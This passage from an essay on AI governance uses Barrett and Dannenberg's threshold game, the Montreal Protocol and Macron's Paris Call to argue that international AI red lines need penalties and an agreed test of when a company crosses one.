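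It also matters how much a party must give up to keep a line. When the threshold was uncertain, more than a third of the students in the 2012 game gave exactly ten chips, the number they could buy cheaply. Biden and Xi similarly gave up little when they agreed on nuclear launch decisions, whereas a company that gives up its best model makes a larger sacrifice, comparable to buying the expensive chips.

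Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that countries facing an uncertain threshold need some other incentive to cooperate. Their example is the Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer partly by restricting trade with countries that stayed out. In their game, a fine of just over €8 for giving fewer than 20 chips would make it worthwhile for a player to give all 20, as long as the player expected the others to do the same. Macron's idea of making market access depend on the Paris Call's principles would work in a similar way. A referee can count chips and customs officers can check a shipment of refrigerants, but governments would need a test that both an AI company and its rivals accepted before they could penalise the company for crossing a line.
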